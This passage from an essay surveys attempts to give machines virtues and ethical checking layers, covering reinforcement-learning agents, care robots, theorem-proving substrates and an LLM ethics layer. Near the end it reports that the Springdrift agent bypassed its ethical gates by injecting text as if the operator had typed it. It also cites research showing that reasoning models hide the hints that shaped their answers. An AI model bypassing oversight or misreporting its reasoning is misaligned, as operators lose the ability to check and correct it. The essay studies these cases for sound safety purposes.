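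Situationism is less of a threat to the robot's own character than to its choice of whom to learn from. Once the robot has a rule, the smell of a bakery won't affect how it applies the rule, though the prover might run out of time. The larger risk is that the robot will learn from a person who only seemed to have the trait. Alfano considers honesty a high-fidelity virtue, which requires near-perfect consistency, so someone who refrains from stealing only 70% of the time is not honest. Suppose each of a seller's reports has an independent 70% chance of being true. The chance that two reports are both true is 0.7², or 49%, so an observer who relied on two reports, as in the simulation, would be fooled about half the time. It would take nine reports to bring the chance below 5%. Govindarajulu and colleagues planned to add degrees of belief to the model, so that a learner could consider a seller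 probably honest after two true reports and wait for more before copying anything.

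## What other ways of making machines virtuous have been tried?

Govindarajulu and colleagues give a machine a virtue in one logical step, by generalizing from an admired person's actions. Other researchers shape a machine's character gradually through feedback, or let the people who deploy a robot adjust its character with a few settings.

### Courage on five islands

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) trained simulated agents in a world called BridgeWorld, where 100 agents live on a central island and cross bridges to four other islands to collect food. Food grows on only one of the four at a time. On each trip out, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent that crossed the same bridge rescues it. Agents can also starve. They can tell each other where the food is or lie about it, attempt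 a rescue or walk on, and share food or keep it. An agent benefits from being selfish in each encounter, but more agents die if everyone is selfish.

Each agent has three virtues, courage, generosity and honesty, and each virtue is a number from −1 to +1. A value of −1 stands for a deficiency such as cowardice and +1 for an excess such as recklessness, following Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than s, the strength of the current, which is a random number from −1 to +1. The attempt always succeeds when s is −1 and always fails when s is +1. A failed attempt kills both agents.

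Under these rules, a moderate level of courage leads to the fewest deaths. A rescue attempt fails with probability (1 + s)/2, and two agents die when it does, so the expected number of deaths is 1 + s. Without an attempt, one agent dies, so trying is worthwhile only when s is below 0. If every agent has courage c, and somebody is always close enough to help, the average number of deaths per fall into the water is 1 − (1 − c²)/4. This average is lowest, at 0.75, when c is 0, and rises to 1 when the agents are all cowardly (c = −1) or all reckless (c = +1).

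Generosity and honesty work more like switches, with no middle course. An agent with any generosity above 0 gives food to whoever begs from it, even if it is close to starving, and an agent with any honesty above 0 tells the truth if it knows where the food is.

After each response, the agent checks whether its "eudaimonia" has gone up or down. Aristotle used this word for a flourishing life, but here it is a score, and the programmer chooses what raises it. Under the selfish standard, ignoring beggars and agents who are drowning raises the score. Under the praise-and-blame standard, agents praise each other for rescues, gifts and truthful answers, and blame each other for the opposite. A third standard mixes selfish and selfless aims. The program reinforces the virtue behind the response if the score rises and weakens it if the score falls.

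In some runs, agents also had exemplars. The program paired each agent with another at random, and if the other had the same standard and a higher score, the agent copied its virtues. These were the average death rates after 1,000 rounds, over ten runs, on the simulation's own scale:

| Standard | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
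| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Mixed | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The mixed standard reduced the death rate by a quarter compared with no learning. Praise and blame hardly helped, and the runs without learning varied so much that the small improvement could be chance. Stenseke attributes this weak result to praise encouraging reckless rescues, which fits the calculation above. Even agents that didn't learn became more cautious over the generations, because the most self-sacrificing agents tended to die first and most newcomers inherited the average virtues of two other agents.

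Copying exemplars helped slightly under the mixed standard but raised the death rate by a third under the selfish one. An agent that copies the highest scorer gets better at whatever the score measures.

Stenseke considers the objection that this is consequentialism in disguise, since outcomes drive the training. He replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. That fairly describes how the agents work, but it doesn't show that the traits they learn are virtues, because the same procedure produces very selfish agents if the programmer chooses a selfish standard. The agents also never face a conflict between virtues, since each type of encounter involves only one virtue.

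### A care robot with adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) observe in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* that people in different places expect different behavior from the same robot, so they let each care home set the robot's character instead of writing new rules for every home. They tested the idea in simulation on a dilemma about medication.

The robot reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident puts off the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot sees that the medicine is still there. It can alert a care worker, which protects the resident's health but overrides the resident's choice. It can record the missed dose and wait for the next one, which respects the choice but may harm the resident. Or it can remind the resident again. One of its built-in rules requires it to alert the care worker.

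A program called an ethical governor decides whether the robot may depart from the rule, using two further sources. The first is a library of cases judged by an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience. The governor finds the three cases most similar to the current one and checks whether the practitioner approved of the action and which value was the reason. The second is the robot's character, which consists of three settings: how much it values the resident's autonomy, how much it values their well-being, and how much risk it accepts.

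An action that breaks a rule has to pass both tests. Suppose the similar cases favor recording the missed dose for the sake of autonomy. Recording has an autonomy score of 0.5, and the governor requires a score of at least (10 − C)/10, where C is the robot's autonomy setting. Recording meets this minimum if C is 6, which requires 0.4, but not if C is 3, which requires 0.7. The expected risk and the loss of well-being must also stay within limits that depend on the other settings.

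Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters. In every run, the resident kept acknowledging the reminders without taking the medicine:

| Character | Painkiller, no earlier doses missed | Painkiller, two doses missed | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | keeps reminding | keeps reminding | alerts at once |
| Values autonomy, accepts risk | records after two more reminders | records after one more reminder | alerts at once |
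| Moderate on all three | records after two more reminders | keeps reminding | alerts at once |
| Values well-being, accepts risk | reminds again, then alerts | alerts at once | alerts at once |

The settings matter when little is at stake. With insulin, where a missed dose can be fatal, the case library supports the rule and every robot alerts the care worker.

The moderate robot did worst in the middle column. Its concern for well-being ruled out recording the missed dose, and its concern for autonomy ruled out an alert, so it kept nagging. Asimov's robot circled the selenium pool for much the same reason. One of the two ethicists who rated the robots gave this behavior 2 out of 5, the lowest rating in the study.

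Averaged over all six cases, the moderate robot scored 4.0, while the two robots with more extreme values and a high tolerance for risk scored 4.3. This is awkward for a design inspired by the golden mean, though two raters are too few to settle anything. Ramanayake and Nallur had also asked the raters to take each robot's character into account, so the ratings partly measure whether a robot acted in character. One ethicist wanted the robots that value autonomy to override the practitioner more often.

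A care home that dislikes the result can change either the settings or the cases, but some combinations remain impossible. No settings make the robot alert at once about a painkiller but only record a missed dose of blood-pressure medicine, because any character strict enough for the first is too strict for the second. That combination would be strange, but a resident with a history of painkiller abuse might need it.

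### Rewarding resemblance to a virtuous pattern

A reinforcement learning system uses its rewards to learn a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) proposed training virtuous agents this way in role-playing games full of moral dilemmas. The proposed method, affinity-based reinforcement learning, adds a penalty for straying from a pattern of virtuous behavior. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula:

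J = E[R] − λL

The agent maximizes J. E[R] is its expected reward, L is the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and those in the virtuous pattern, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

In a made-up example, a border guard can refuse a bribe, for a reward of 0, or accept it, for a reward of b. The virtuous pattern is to refuse with probability 0.9. If the guard refuses with probability p, the expected reward minus the penalty is J = b(1 − p) − λ(p − 0.9)², which is greatest at p = 0.9 − b/(2λ), or at 0 if that is negative.

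| Bribe (b) | Weight (λ) | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |

With a heavier penalty, the guard comes closer to the pattern, but it always accepts a bribe ten times larger. Raising λ increases the bribe needed to corrupt the guard, but a large enough bribe still works. Even with an enormous λ, the guard accepts one bribe in ten, because the pattern itself allows some bribes.

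Vishwanath and Omlin (2024), in *Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments*, tried the method on a game of this kind, based on *Papers, Please*. The player is an immigration officer who earns a salary for processing travelers correctly, needs money to feed and heat a family, and is sometimes offered a bribe. According to Ghasemi and Crowley, the agent moved toward the virtuous pattern whether the risk of arrest was high or low, and a larger λ strengthened this effect. Ghasemi and Crowley object that the game had only one agent and that the results were sensitive to the choice of λ and of the pattern.

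Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, moved to a harder game with two agents, based on a board game about a couple. Each player has secret goals for traits such as discipline, gentleness and curiosity, and both need to be satisfied with the relationship. In each scene, they choose among three options that raise or lower their traits, and choosing the same option usually makes them happier. Agents trained with a standard multi-agent learning method did badly at both the personal and the shared goals. Agents whose affinities varied with the situation did better at both.

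This shows that the method can steer behavior in a fairly complicated setting. It is weaker evidence about virtue, because the affinities help an agent reach whatever trait goals are on its cards. The game deals these goals at random, and they can be negative, so a player might have to reach −7 in sensitivity.

Ghasemi and Crowley want researchers to test whether a learned disposition lasts when the incentives or the agent's partners change, as a virtue should. The border guard would fail this test if someone offered a larger bribe. They also sketch a system in which a filter first blocks forbidden actions, and a second component then chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one. The filter would stop the guard from taking any bribe, but through a rule rather than a virtue. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing all ethical guidance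 to a single number.

### Is machine learning a kind of practical wisdom?

Berberich and Diepold (2018) argue in *The Virtuous Machine* that virtue ethics suits modern AI better than rival ethical theories do. Aristotle held that practical wisdom comes only through experience, and machine learning improves a machine's performance through experience. They conclude that if performance means acting virtuously, a machine could acquire practical wisdom, but only by learning.

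They name three sources for the reward that would guide such learning: other people's negative reactions to bad behavior, the machine's review of its own past actions, and its observation of exemplars. For the third, they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody act and works out which rewards would best explain that behavior. The machine then trains on those rewards. This differs from the exemplar logic, in which the machine copies a habit. A robot that inferred that a seller cares about buyers might help a buyer in a way the seller never had occasion to.

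Berberich and Diepold's best point is that a moral agent has to notice what matters before it can decide what to do. When an elderly woman boards a full bus, it is easy to work out that one should offer her a seat, and the hard part is looking up and noticing her. A robot never has to do this if its programmers have already labeled the relevant facts, as in the trolley simulations. Berberich and Diepold think a machine could learn such attention from experience. They doubt that anyone could add morality to a finished system as a separate module, an approach that a later section describes.

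The analogy is weaker here because a chess program improves by winning more games, whereas somebody has to decide what acting more virtuously means before a machine can improve at it. Berberich and Diepold admit that specifying a reward for virtue is the main difficulty. With inverse reinforcement learning, people instead have to choose exemplars for the machine to learn from, and Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture could do this democratically. Because records of historical saints are too few and too remote from modern life, they would ask many people to act out standard situations, and hope that being recorded would make them behave better than usual.

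They also make a much bolder claim, that virtue would keep a superintelligent machine under control. A temperate machine would not want limitless self-improvement, because that would be excessive, or want to rewrite its own temperance, because temperance would be part of its character. A courageous machine would accept being switched off for a good reason, but if a child ordered it on a whim, the machine could ask the child to justify the order. These conclusions follow if the machine really has these virtues, but they don't help us distinguish a temperate machine from one that has only behaved temperately so far.

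### How many examples does a virtue take?

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks what a machine would need in order to learn a virtue such as courage from labeled examples. In a standard model of learning, the number of examples that is enough is

n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers possible, ε is the tolerated error rate, and δ is the accepted chance of drawing a misleading set of examples.

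Suppose each situation has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody is in danger and whether help is on the way. Let ε and δ both be 5%. If the learner considers every possible rule for sorting these situations into "courage calls for action" and "it doesn't", |H| is 2 to the power of 2²⁰, and n is about 14.5 million, even though there are only about a million different situations. If the learner considers only rules that list some features that must be present and others that must be absent, |H| is 3²⁰, and 500 examples are enough.

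The saving comes entirely from an assumption about what courage is like. If courage has exceptions that don't fit into one list, the second learner can't represent it, however many examples it sees. A better algorithm wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Stenseke cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if all possible patterns are equally likely, every learning method does equally well on average. In predicting sun or rain, every method would be right half the time on average.

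The formula also assumes that the correct rule is among those the learner considers, that every label is right, and that the robot will later meet the same mix of situations it met in training. Each assumption is doubtful for virtues. People disagree about which acts are courageous, and the emergencies that matter most are rare. Berberich and Diepold point out that staging real emergencies would be wrong and that harmless imitations would lack the danger that defines an emergency.

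Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to find the rule in a reasonable time. The virtues in BridgeWorld are a special case of rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. A computer can find such a rule efficiently if one fits the examples perfectly, but if some labels are wrong, finding the rule that fits best is NP-hard. An efficient method for doing so would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

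Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, because consequentialist and deontological reasoning run into similar limits. This is less discouraging than it sounds, since the results concern the worst case, and Stenseke acknowledges that large neural networks learn far better in practice than theory can explain. People are also far from perfect moral learners. The assumptions that make learning possible still need to be justified, which is a question for ethics rather than computer science.

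### Character in language models

Stenseke notes that language models present the opposite learning problem. The agents in BridgeWorld start with random dispositions and have to learn good ones. A language model has already learned from vast amounts of human writing, including both kind and cruel advice, and its developers have to narrow what it produces.

*EudAImonia*, an article in a journal on Christianity and science, proposes training models to be virtuous with a method that builds on reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In that technique, one model scores another model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scoring model could, for instance, work from a description of honesty instead of a list of forbidden statements. This would cover situations that no rule mentions, but because the scorer scores only the answers, a model could learn to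 sound honest without having an honest disposition.

Changing the incentives and partner, as Ghasemi and Crowley recommend, would be a good way to find out. If a model readily admits mistakes in conversation, one could give it a programming task that rewards only a passing test and see whether it still reports that its program doesn't work. Ramanayake and Nallur are skeptical of relying on learned behavior alone. They warn that a neural network trained on the conduct of care workers may act inconsistently even in situations from its training data.

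### What people supply, what they can explain and what they can prove

| Method | Supplied by hand | Explanation afterward | What one could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar logic | vocabulary, utilities and, in the simulation, the exemplar | a derivation, step by step | that an action follows from the premises |
| BridgeWorld agents | the list of virtues, which situations call for them, and the standard of success | the value of the virtue that produced the action | in which currents an agent will attempt a rescue |
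| Adjustable care robot | rules, scores, judged cases and character settings | the rules broken, the similar cases and the limits that decided | that the governor approves no rule-breaking action that the similar cases oppose |
| Affinity-based learning | rewards, the virtuous pattern and its weight | which pattern training favored | in very simple games, how large a bribe the agent will resist |

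None of these methods derives its ethics entirely from experience. Even the BridgeWorld agents, which adjust their own virtues, depend on a standard of success that someone else chose.

A machine's behavior gets harder to explain as more of it comes from training. Berberich and Diepold consider this the most pressing problem for virtuous machines. A machine that follows rules can cite the rule, but one that acts from a learned virtue would have to show how experience formed that virtue, which is nearly impossible with a neural network. They add that anyone the machine has harmed is entitled to an explanation.

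The care robot avoids this by keeping its cases in a form people can read. When it breaks rules, it reports which ones, which value the action serves, and that experts favored the action in similar circumstances. A family that disagrees can look up the three cases and ask the practitioner about them.

Proofs about these machines cover less than they may appear to. The guarantee for the care robot, for example, covers only what the governor does with the cases it finds. If the library contains no case about insulin, the three most similar cases may all concern painkillers, and the governor could let the robot stay silent when that is dangerous without violating the guarantee.

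## How would the reasoning be connected to a working robot?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two ways to use their formal version of the doctrine of double effect (DDE). Engineers can build a robot on the logic from the start, or they can add a DDE layer that checks what an existing system, such as a planner or a neural network, does. The first way gives the prover direct access to the robot's beliefs and intentions, but few robots are built like that. The second could cover many more machines, if they expose enough information and nothing can bypass the layer.

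### Below the applications

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, illustrate the danger of bypassing a robot's ethical controls with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company buys an empathy module for its care robots. One robot looks after a man who will die of leukemia within three months. His six-year-old daughter will then probably end up on the streets. The robot sees a television drama in which a dying chemistry teacher makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. The module selects this as the right course of action and instructs the robot to do the same.

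The robot's operating system has only shallow safety rules, such as one against firing a gun at a person, and the plan violates none of them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want an "ethical substrate" instead, a layer between the robot's sensors and motors and all of its higher-level programs. Every planned action would have to pass through this layer, and ideally every new or updated module would too. A module could work in any way, even randomly, as long as it came with a description of its knowledge and of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden.

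A simplified version of the story shows why checking each module separately is not enough:

1. The empathy module makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs.
2. Another module reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any.
3. The robot knows that taking care of this need means giving the patient money, and that it must have money to give.
4. It can get money only by selling drugs or by some legal activity.
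5. Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Each module is consistent on its own, but together their statements commit the robot to selling drugs and also forbid it. The theorem prover SNARK finds this contradiction. The substrate can then reject the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the statements consistent. But the smallest change isn't necessarily the right one, because deleting the ban on illegal acts is as small a change as deleting the duty to the patient. The designers would therefore have to mark some premises as unchangeable.

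Theft is another reason to build the ethical controls into the robot's substrate. If terrorists steal a military robot whose controls run as an ordinary program, they can delete the program. Controls in the substrate are harder to remove, but this doesn't help if the wrong people control the substrate. They could use the robot's ability to work out which actions would spare people to find actions that would hurt people instead.

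In 2015 the lab's own system did not meet this requirement. Its reasoner was added to a robotic platform called DIARC, which used it only in situations that seemed ethically charged. The system first ran a fast, shallow check. If that check showed that the situation needed more thought, the system looked for a similar past decision, then reasoned in DCEC, and finally in a version of DCEC that could handle counterfactuals. If the first check wrongly treated a situation as harmless, the system never ran the prover on it.

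### A robot that yields to temptation

Jones knows that he ought not to drink until he passes out, and earnestly wants not to, but in good company he does it anyway. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, use this example to introduce akrasia, or weakness of will. Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce the paper's picture of a robot as a fixed substrate on which people can install and remove modules. Suppose somebody has added a battery module to the rescue robot. The eight conditions for akrasia then amount to this:

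1. The robot believes that it ought to lift the beam at time 3.
2. It desires to go to its charger at time 3.
3. Going to the charger rules out lifting the beam, and the robot knows this.
4. At time 3 the desire overrides the belief, and the robot goes to the charger because of the desire.
5. Later, it believes that it should have lifted the beam.

Each module may work as intended, but nothing ensures that the robot will put its duty first. The 2014 paper includes a demonstration in which two real robots are tempted to violate the principles of just war.

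DCEC's own rules almost rule out such a robot. If the duty is real and the robot believes that it applies, the rule about duty implies that the robot intends to lift the beam. The reasoner can then infer that the robot lifts it, which contradicts the trip to the charger. A proof in DCEC that a robot will do its duty therefore assumes that no other module can take over the motors. An ethical substrate would help make this assumption true, because the battery module's command would have to pass through the substrate.

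### What the layer needs to know

Even a layer that nothing can bypass needs information about the system above it. In the earlier example of two self-driving cars, each car hits a dog to avoid a person, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord stipulate that the cars have the same available actions and utility function. Since only the first car complies with DDE, they conclude that a checker also needs access to intentions.

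One objection is that a checker could derive the intentions from the utilities. They reply that winning a million dollars has high utility, but most rational people don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. A one-in-ten-million chance of a million dollars has an expected value of only ten cents. An intention depends at least on the utility of an outcome and the perceived chance of achieving it. They consider it an open question how motivations turn into intentions.

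The million-dollar example is convincing, but the one about the cars is less clear. If the second car likes killing dogs, its own utilities presumably differ from the first car's. The cars can share a utility function only if it measures how good outcomes are for the world rather than what each car wants. In that case, the example shows that a machine's intentions can't be inferred from an evaluator's scores, but it doesn't rule out deriving them from the machine's own utilities and beliefs.

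Govindarajulu and Bringsjord distinguish black boxes, which reveal only what goes in and what comes out, from white boxes, whose beliefs and intentions are fully open to inspection. They consider it impossible to verify that a black box complies with DDE. Their gray-box requirement is the least that a checker needs. For a system a at any time t, the checker must be able to establish the following, whenever they are true:

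- **Intentions.** I(a, t, φ) or ¬I(a, t, φ). The system intends φ, or it doesn't.
- **Prohibitions.** O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) or ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ). In situation σ, the system ought to avoid φ, or it has no such duty.

(The 2017 paper gives only the second formula for prohibitions, but the group's later paper on guns allows for both.) This is enough to check DDE's conditions about prohibitions and intentions. To check the rest, the layer also needs information about each action's effects, how good or bad they are, and which are means to others.

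### Adapting a planner and a decision process

A STRIPS-style planner already comes close to meeting the requirement. It represents a state as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the planner can use it, a list of facts it adds, and a list of facts it deletes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to an explicit goal, which the checker can use as the system's intention. If the overseers also rank the actions from forbidden to obligatory, the checker can take the prohibitions from that ranking.

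For F4, the condition about means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose a simple definition. An effect e₁ is a means to e₂ if e₁ is a precondition of one action in the plan and a later action adds e₂. Suppose a robot has two jobs, to free Ann and to keep the floor clear, and makes this plan:

1. Break down the door. This adds "the door is open" and "the vase is broken".
2. Sweep up the pieces. A precondition is "the vase is broken".
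3. Lift the beam. This adds "Ann is free".

The broken vase is a precondition of step 2, and step 3 comes later, so the vase counts as a means to freeing Ann, even though the sweeping has nothing to do with her. The definition also misses some real means, because it requires two actions and a plan with only one can never fail the test. If a planner treats pushing P₃ in front of the trolley as a single action that kills P₃ and stops the trolley, the push passes. The first problem is easy to fix by counting e₁ as a means only if the action that needs it contributes to e₂. The second depends on how finely the modeler divides up the actions.

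The other sketch concerns partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent is uncertain about the current state and chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. Such a model normally treats each state as a single unit. If a state has a reward of 4, the checker can't tell whether that is 4 for a harmless rescue or 10 for a rescue minus 6 for an injured bystander. A factored process solves this by describing each state with variables, such as whether Ann is safe and whether the bystander is hurt. The reward is then the sum of the utilities of their values:

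reward(s) = Σ μ(sᵢ = vᵢ)

The designers can also specify goal states, which the checker treats as the system's intentions. But the specified goal may not determine the system's behavior. Suppose the second car's only goal state is to reach its destination, while its reward includes +1 for every dead dog. It would swerve to hit dogs whenever the detour was short enough, yet a checker that used only the goal state would find no intention to kill them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present both sketches as preliminary work.

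### Robots that rescue robots

Alan Winfield's robot uses a much simpler layer, a "consequence engine" that simulates the robot's possible next actions. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) describes how the robot chooses among them. If every action would leave the human equally safe, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least unsafe for the human.

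In the rescue trials, the ethical robot cut across the path of the robot that stood in for a human, which triggered that robot's collision avoidance and sent it away from a virtual hole. When Winfield's team added a second stand-in, they deliberately gave the ethical robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought such a rule should come from ethicists, not engineers. These were the results of 33 runs:

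| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

The robot saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. There was clearly time to rescue one of each pair, so a robot with the same ethics could have saved at least 33 by picking one at random and sticking to its choice. *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) showed a later version, coded by Dieter Vanderelst, that was still indecisive but could save both. Winfield concluded from this work that a robot doesn't have to be sentient to be ethical.

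The engine predicts the consequences of each action, which is most of what a checker needs to weigh good against harm. But it has no prohibitions and doesn't represent intentions, so it could not meet the gray-box requirement without additions. Its rule also ignores harm to the robot whenever the choice makes any difference to the human. Taken literally, the rule would have the robot destroy itself to save someone from a bruise. The threshold in DDE* would forbid this if losing the robot counted as worse than the bruise.

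### When the sensors disagree

Winfield's team told the robot where the hole was. Outside the laboratory, a robot has to find out, and its sources may conflict. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, examine this problem in an earlier version of the case of the two men and the car engine. A NATO squad hears that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack, and considers destroying it. An adjudicating agent applies DDE. Only one condition is in doubt, whether the good sufficiently outweighs the harm, and this depends on who is inside. As reports arrive, the agent's belief that the strike fails the condition changes in strength, on a scale from 1 to 4:

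| Latest report | Strength |
|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports a person who is both inside and not inside | 2 |
| Radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | 1 |
| The repaired drone sees that they are civilians with a car engine | 3 |

The agent ends up refusing to sanction the strike. It also handles the faulty drone sensibly, treating its contradictory report as withholding judgment.

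The final score is less reassuring because the two drones oppose the strike for incompatible reasons: the first found nobody in the building, and the second found civilians there. By the end, two other machines have detected people inside, so the first drone is evidently wrong, but its report still counts. Without that report, the repaired drone and the radar would be tied. Here the error makes the agent more cautious, but in another case a mistaken report could help to approve a strike. Bringsjord and colleagues want each machine to support its report with an argument, so that a strong argument can defeat a weak one. However, they define strength only by comparing how many agents hold each view.

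They describe their method as four steps: choose an ethical theory, automate the reasoning, build it into the robot's operating system, and install that in a physical robot. For the hospital case, they completed only the first step, though they implemented part of the reasoning in ShadowProver. They argue that the operating system work would need no new research, but concede that they assumed the machines could perceive well enough.

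### A gun that locks itself

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), by the same group, proposes putting ethical reasoning into weapons that people carry, and describes two simulations. In the first, an AI locks the gun of a man who is about to shoot innocent people. It proves that shooting is forbidden, using the principle that killing is wrong because it deprives the victims of any chance to reach their goals, and it fails to prove that DDE overrides the ban. In the second, the AI proves that DDE permits killing the attacker to save four law enforcement officers, so it allows the shot. ShadowProver took less than a second for the first proof and three seconds for the second. Three seconds is a long time in a gunfight, and if the prover takes longer, the gun may stay locked when it is needed to save the officers.

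The 2017 test for means gives a sensible result here. If the reasoner deletes every formula about the attacker, nobody threatens the officers and they survive. The attacker's death is therefore not a means to saving anyone, unlike P₃'s death in the pushing case.

The rule about goals needs more work. Roughly, one person prevents another from reaching a goal if the first knows that the second will reach it unless blocked, knows that a certain action will block it, and performs that action. The simulations include a ban on this, which only DDE can override. Both locking the shooter's gun and buying the last loaf of bread in front of someone who wants it would therefore need a justification under DDE.

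The AI must also be able to learn what the person holding the gun intends. This is the gray-box requirement applied to a human, who is closer to a black box than most robots are. The AI might rule out self-defense from the circumstances, but circumstances alone may not distinguish a hunter from a murderer carrying the same rifle through the same woods.

Bringsjord and colleagues answer three objections:

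- **Why not just enforce the law?** The same logic could do that, but they want the AI to be ethically correct even where local laws diverge wildly from standard Western ethics.
- **Outlaw manufacturers would leave the AI out.** The men who attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris used rifles that had come from Slovakia. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that AI in a city full of sensors could spot attackers on their way and stop them. This would turn a lock on a weapon into surveillance of a whole city.
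- **Hackers would remove it.** They suggest building the controls into hardware that nobody can change, and admit that this challenge needs a longer discussion.

Another suggestion is a car that shuts down if the driver is drunk. This is much easier, because a sensor can measure alcohol but not a murderous intention.

### Learning to act on reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) combines a reasoning module with trained neural networks. A simulated agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it collides with people, it might push them off the bridge. Other people fall into the water and drown unless the agent rescues them.

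The reasoning module starts with no moral rules. If the agent passes a drowning person, a "moral judge", which in these experiments is another program, reports the duty the agent violated and the fact that gave rise to it. The module then adds a rule, such as "if somebody is in the water, rescue them". It learns from further feedback which duty takes priority in a conflict. One network carries out deliveries and another carries out rescues. A third estimates how likely each action is to push somebody off the bridge, and blocks any action for which the estimate exceeds a limit.

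Dargasz compared this agent with one trained on a single reward that combined all three aims. Each had 1,000 test episodes:

| | Agent with reasons | Agent with a single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reasoning agent detected a conflict of duties 44 times, which matches the number of people it pushed. The judge had taught it to put rescue first. The other agent learned that it could let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the drowning person in time. It also learned where people fell in and waited there, so it rescued more people. This habit would be useless on a different map.

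So the agent with readable reasons did more harm, because it applied a strict priority when a short wait would have satisfied both duties. DDE would probably have forbidden the pushes as well, since there is no net gain if one person drowns so that another can live. But anyone who inspects the reasoning agent can find the rule responsible and change it, which is harder to do with the other agent because its tendency to wait is encoded in its network.

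Adding an ethical layer to a finished robot can keep it harmless but make it useless, unless the robot has learned to work with the layer. Dargasz ran a further test on a map with two bridges, one of them permanently blocked by a person. When Dargasz trained the delivery network without the safety filter and then switched the filter on, the agent kept trying to cross the blocked bridge, the filter kept stopping it, and the agent delivered none of 1,000 packages. When Dargasz trained it with the filter on, the agent used the other bridge, delivered all 1,000 packages and pushed nobody.

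Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee that the networks carry out a duty as people meant it, either. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while somebody was on it. The network had learned only not to push anyone, so the agent walked onto the bridge anyway.

### A language model behind three gates

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program that runs a language-model agent for weeks at a time and puts an ethical layer around it. The layer's three gates check incoming messages, each use of a tool, and finished answers. The layer first scores how far a proposed output departs from what the operator wants, multiplying the importance of each feature by the size of the problem. For example, an email that revealed internal web addresses and system details scored 64 out of 125, or 0.51. The limit for email was 0.50, so the layer blocked the email.

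The system passes problematic cases to a "normative calculus", a set of fixed rules inspired by the philosopher Lawrence Becker's version of Stoic ethics. Each norm has one of 14 levels of priority, with ethical norms above legal ones and etiquette near the bottom. It has one of three strengths (required, ought or indifferent) and is either possible or impossible to follow. A norm at a higher level beats one at a lower level, the stronger norm wins within a level, and an impossible norm has no force. This makes 14 × 3 × 2 = 84 kinds of norm and 84² = 7,056 pairs. Brady tested every pair and found that the calculus always gave a result, gave the same result each time it compared the same pair, and never favored a norm less after it became stronger. The system also records which rules it applied, so the operator can trace each decision.

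This checks the calculus completely but not the whole system, because a language model does much of the scoring beforehand. If that model rates a cruel message as harmless, the calculus may never receive the case. Brady does not claim to guarantee safety, and the evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days.

During that time, the agent found a way around the layer. One tool let the agent's helper programs insert text into the main program as if the operator had typed it, and the layer checks what the operator types less strictly. Brady confirmed the flaw and replaced the tool. The ethical substrate is supposed to prevent this kind of bypass.

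### Can anyone read a neural network's intentions?

Springdrift's gates check what a language model writes and does, not what it intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that a black box could output its intentions, but that the checker would then depend on the black box to report them honestly.

There is good reason not to depend on a network's reports about itself. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Those models are now old. Brady (2026) reports a case in which Springdrift's agent correctly diagnosed a fault in its own records, but he chose it as an illustration and didn't systematically check the accuracy of the agent's reports. That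 report was also easy to check because the logs contained the answer, whereas no log lists a network's intentions.

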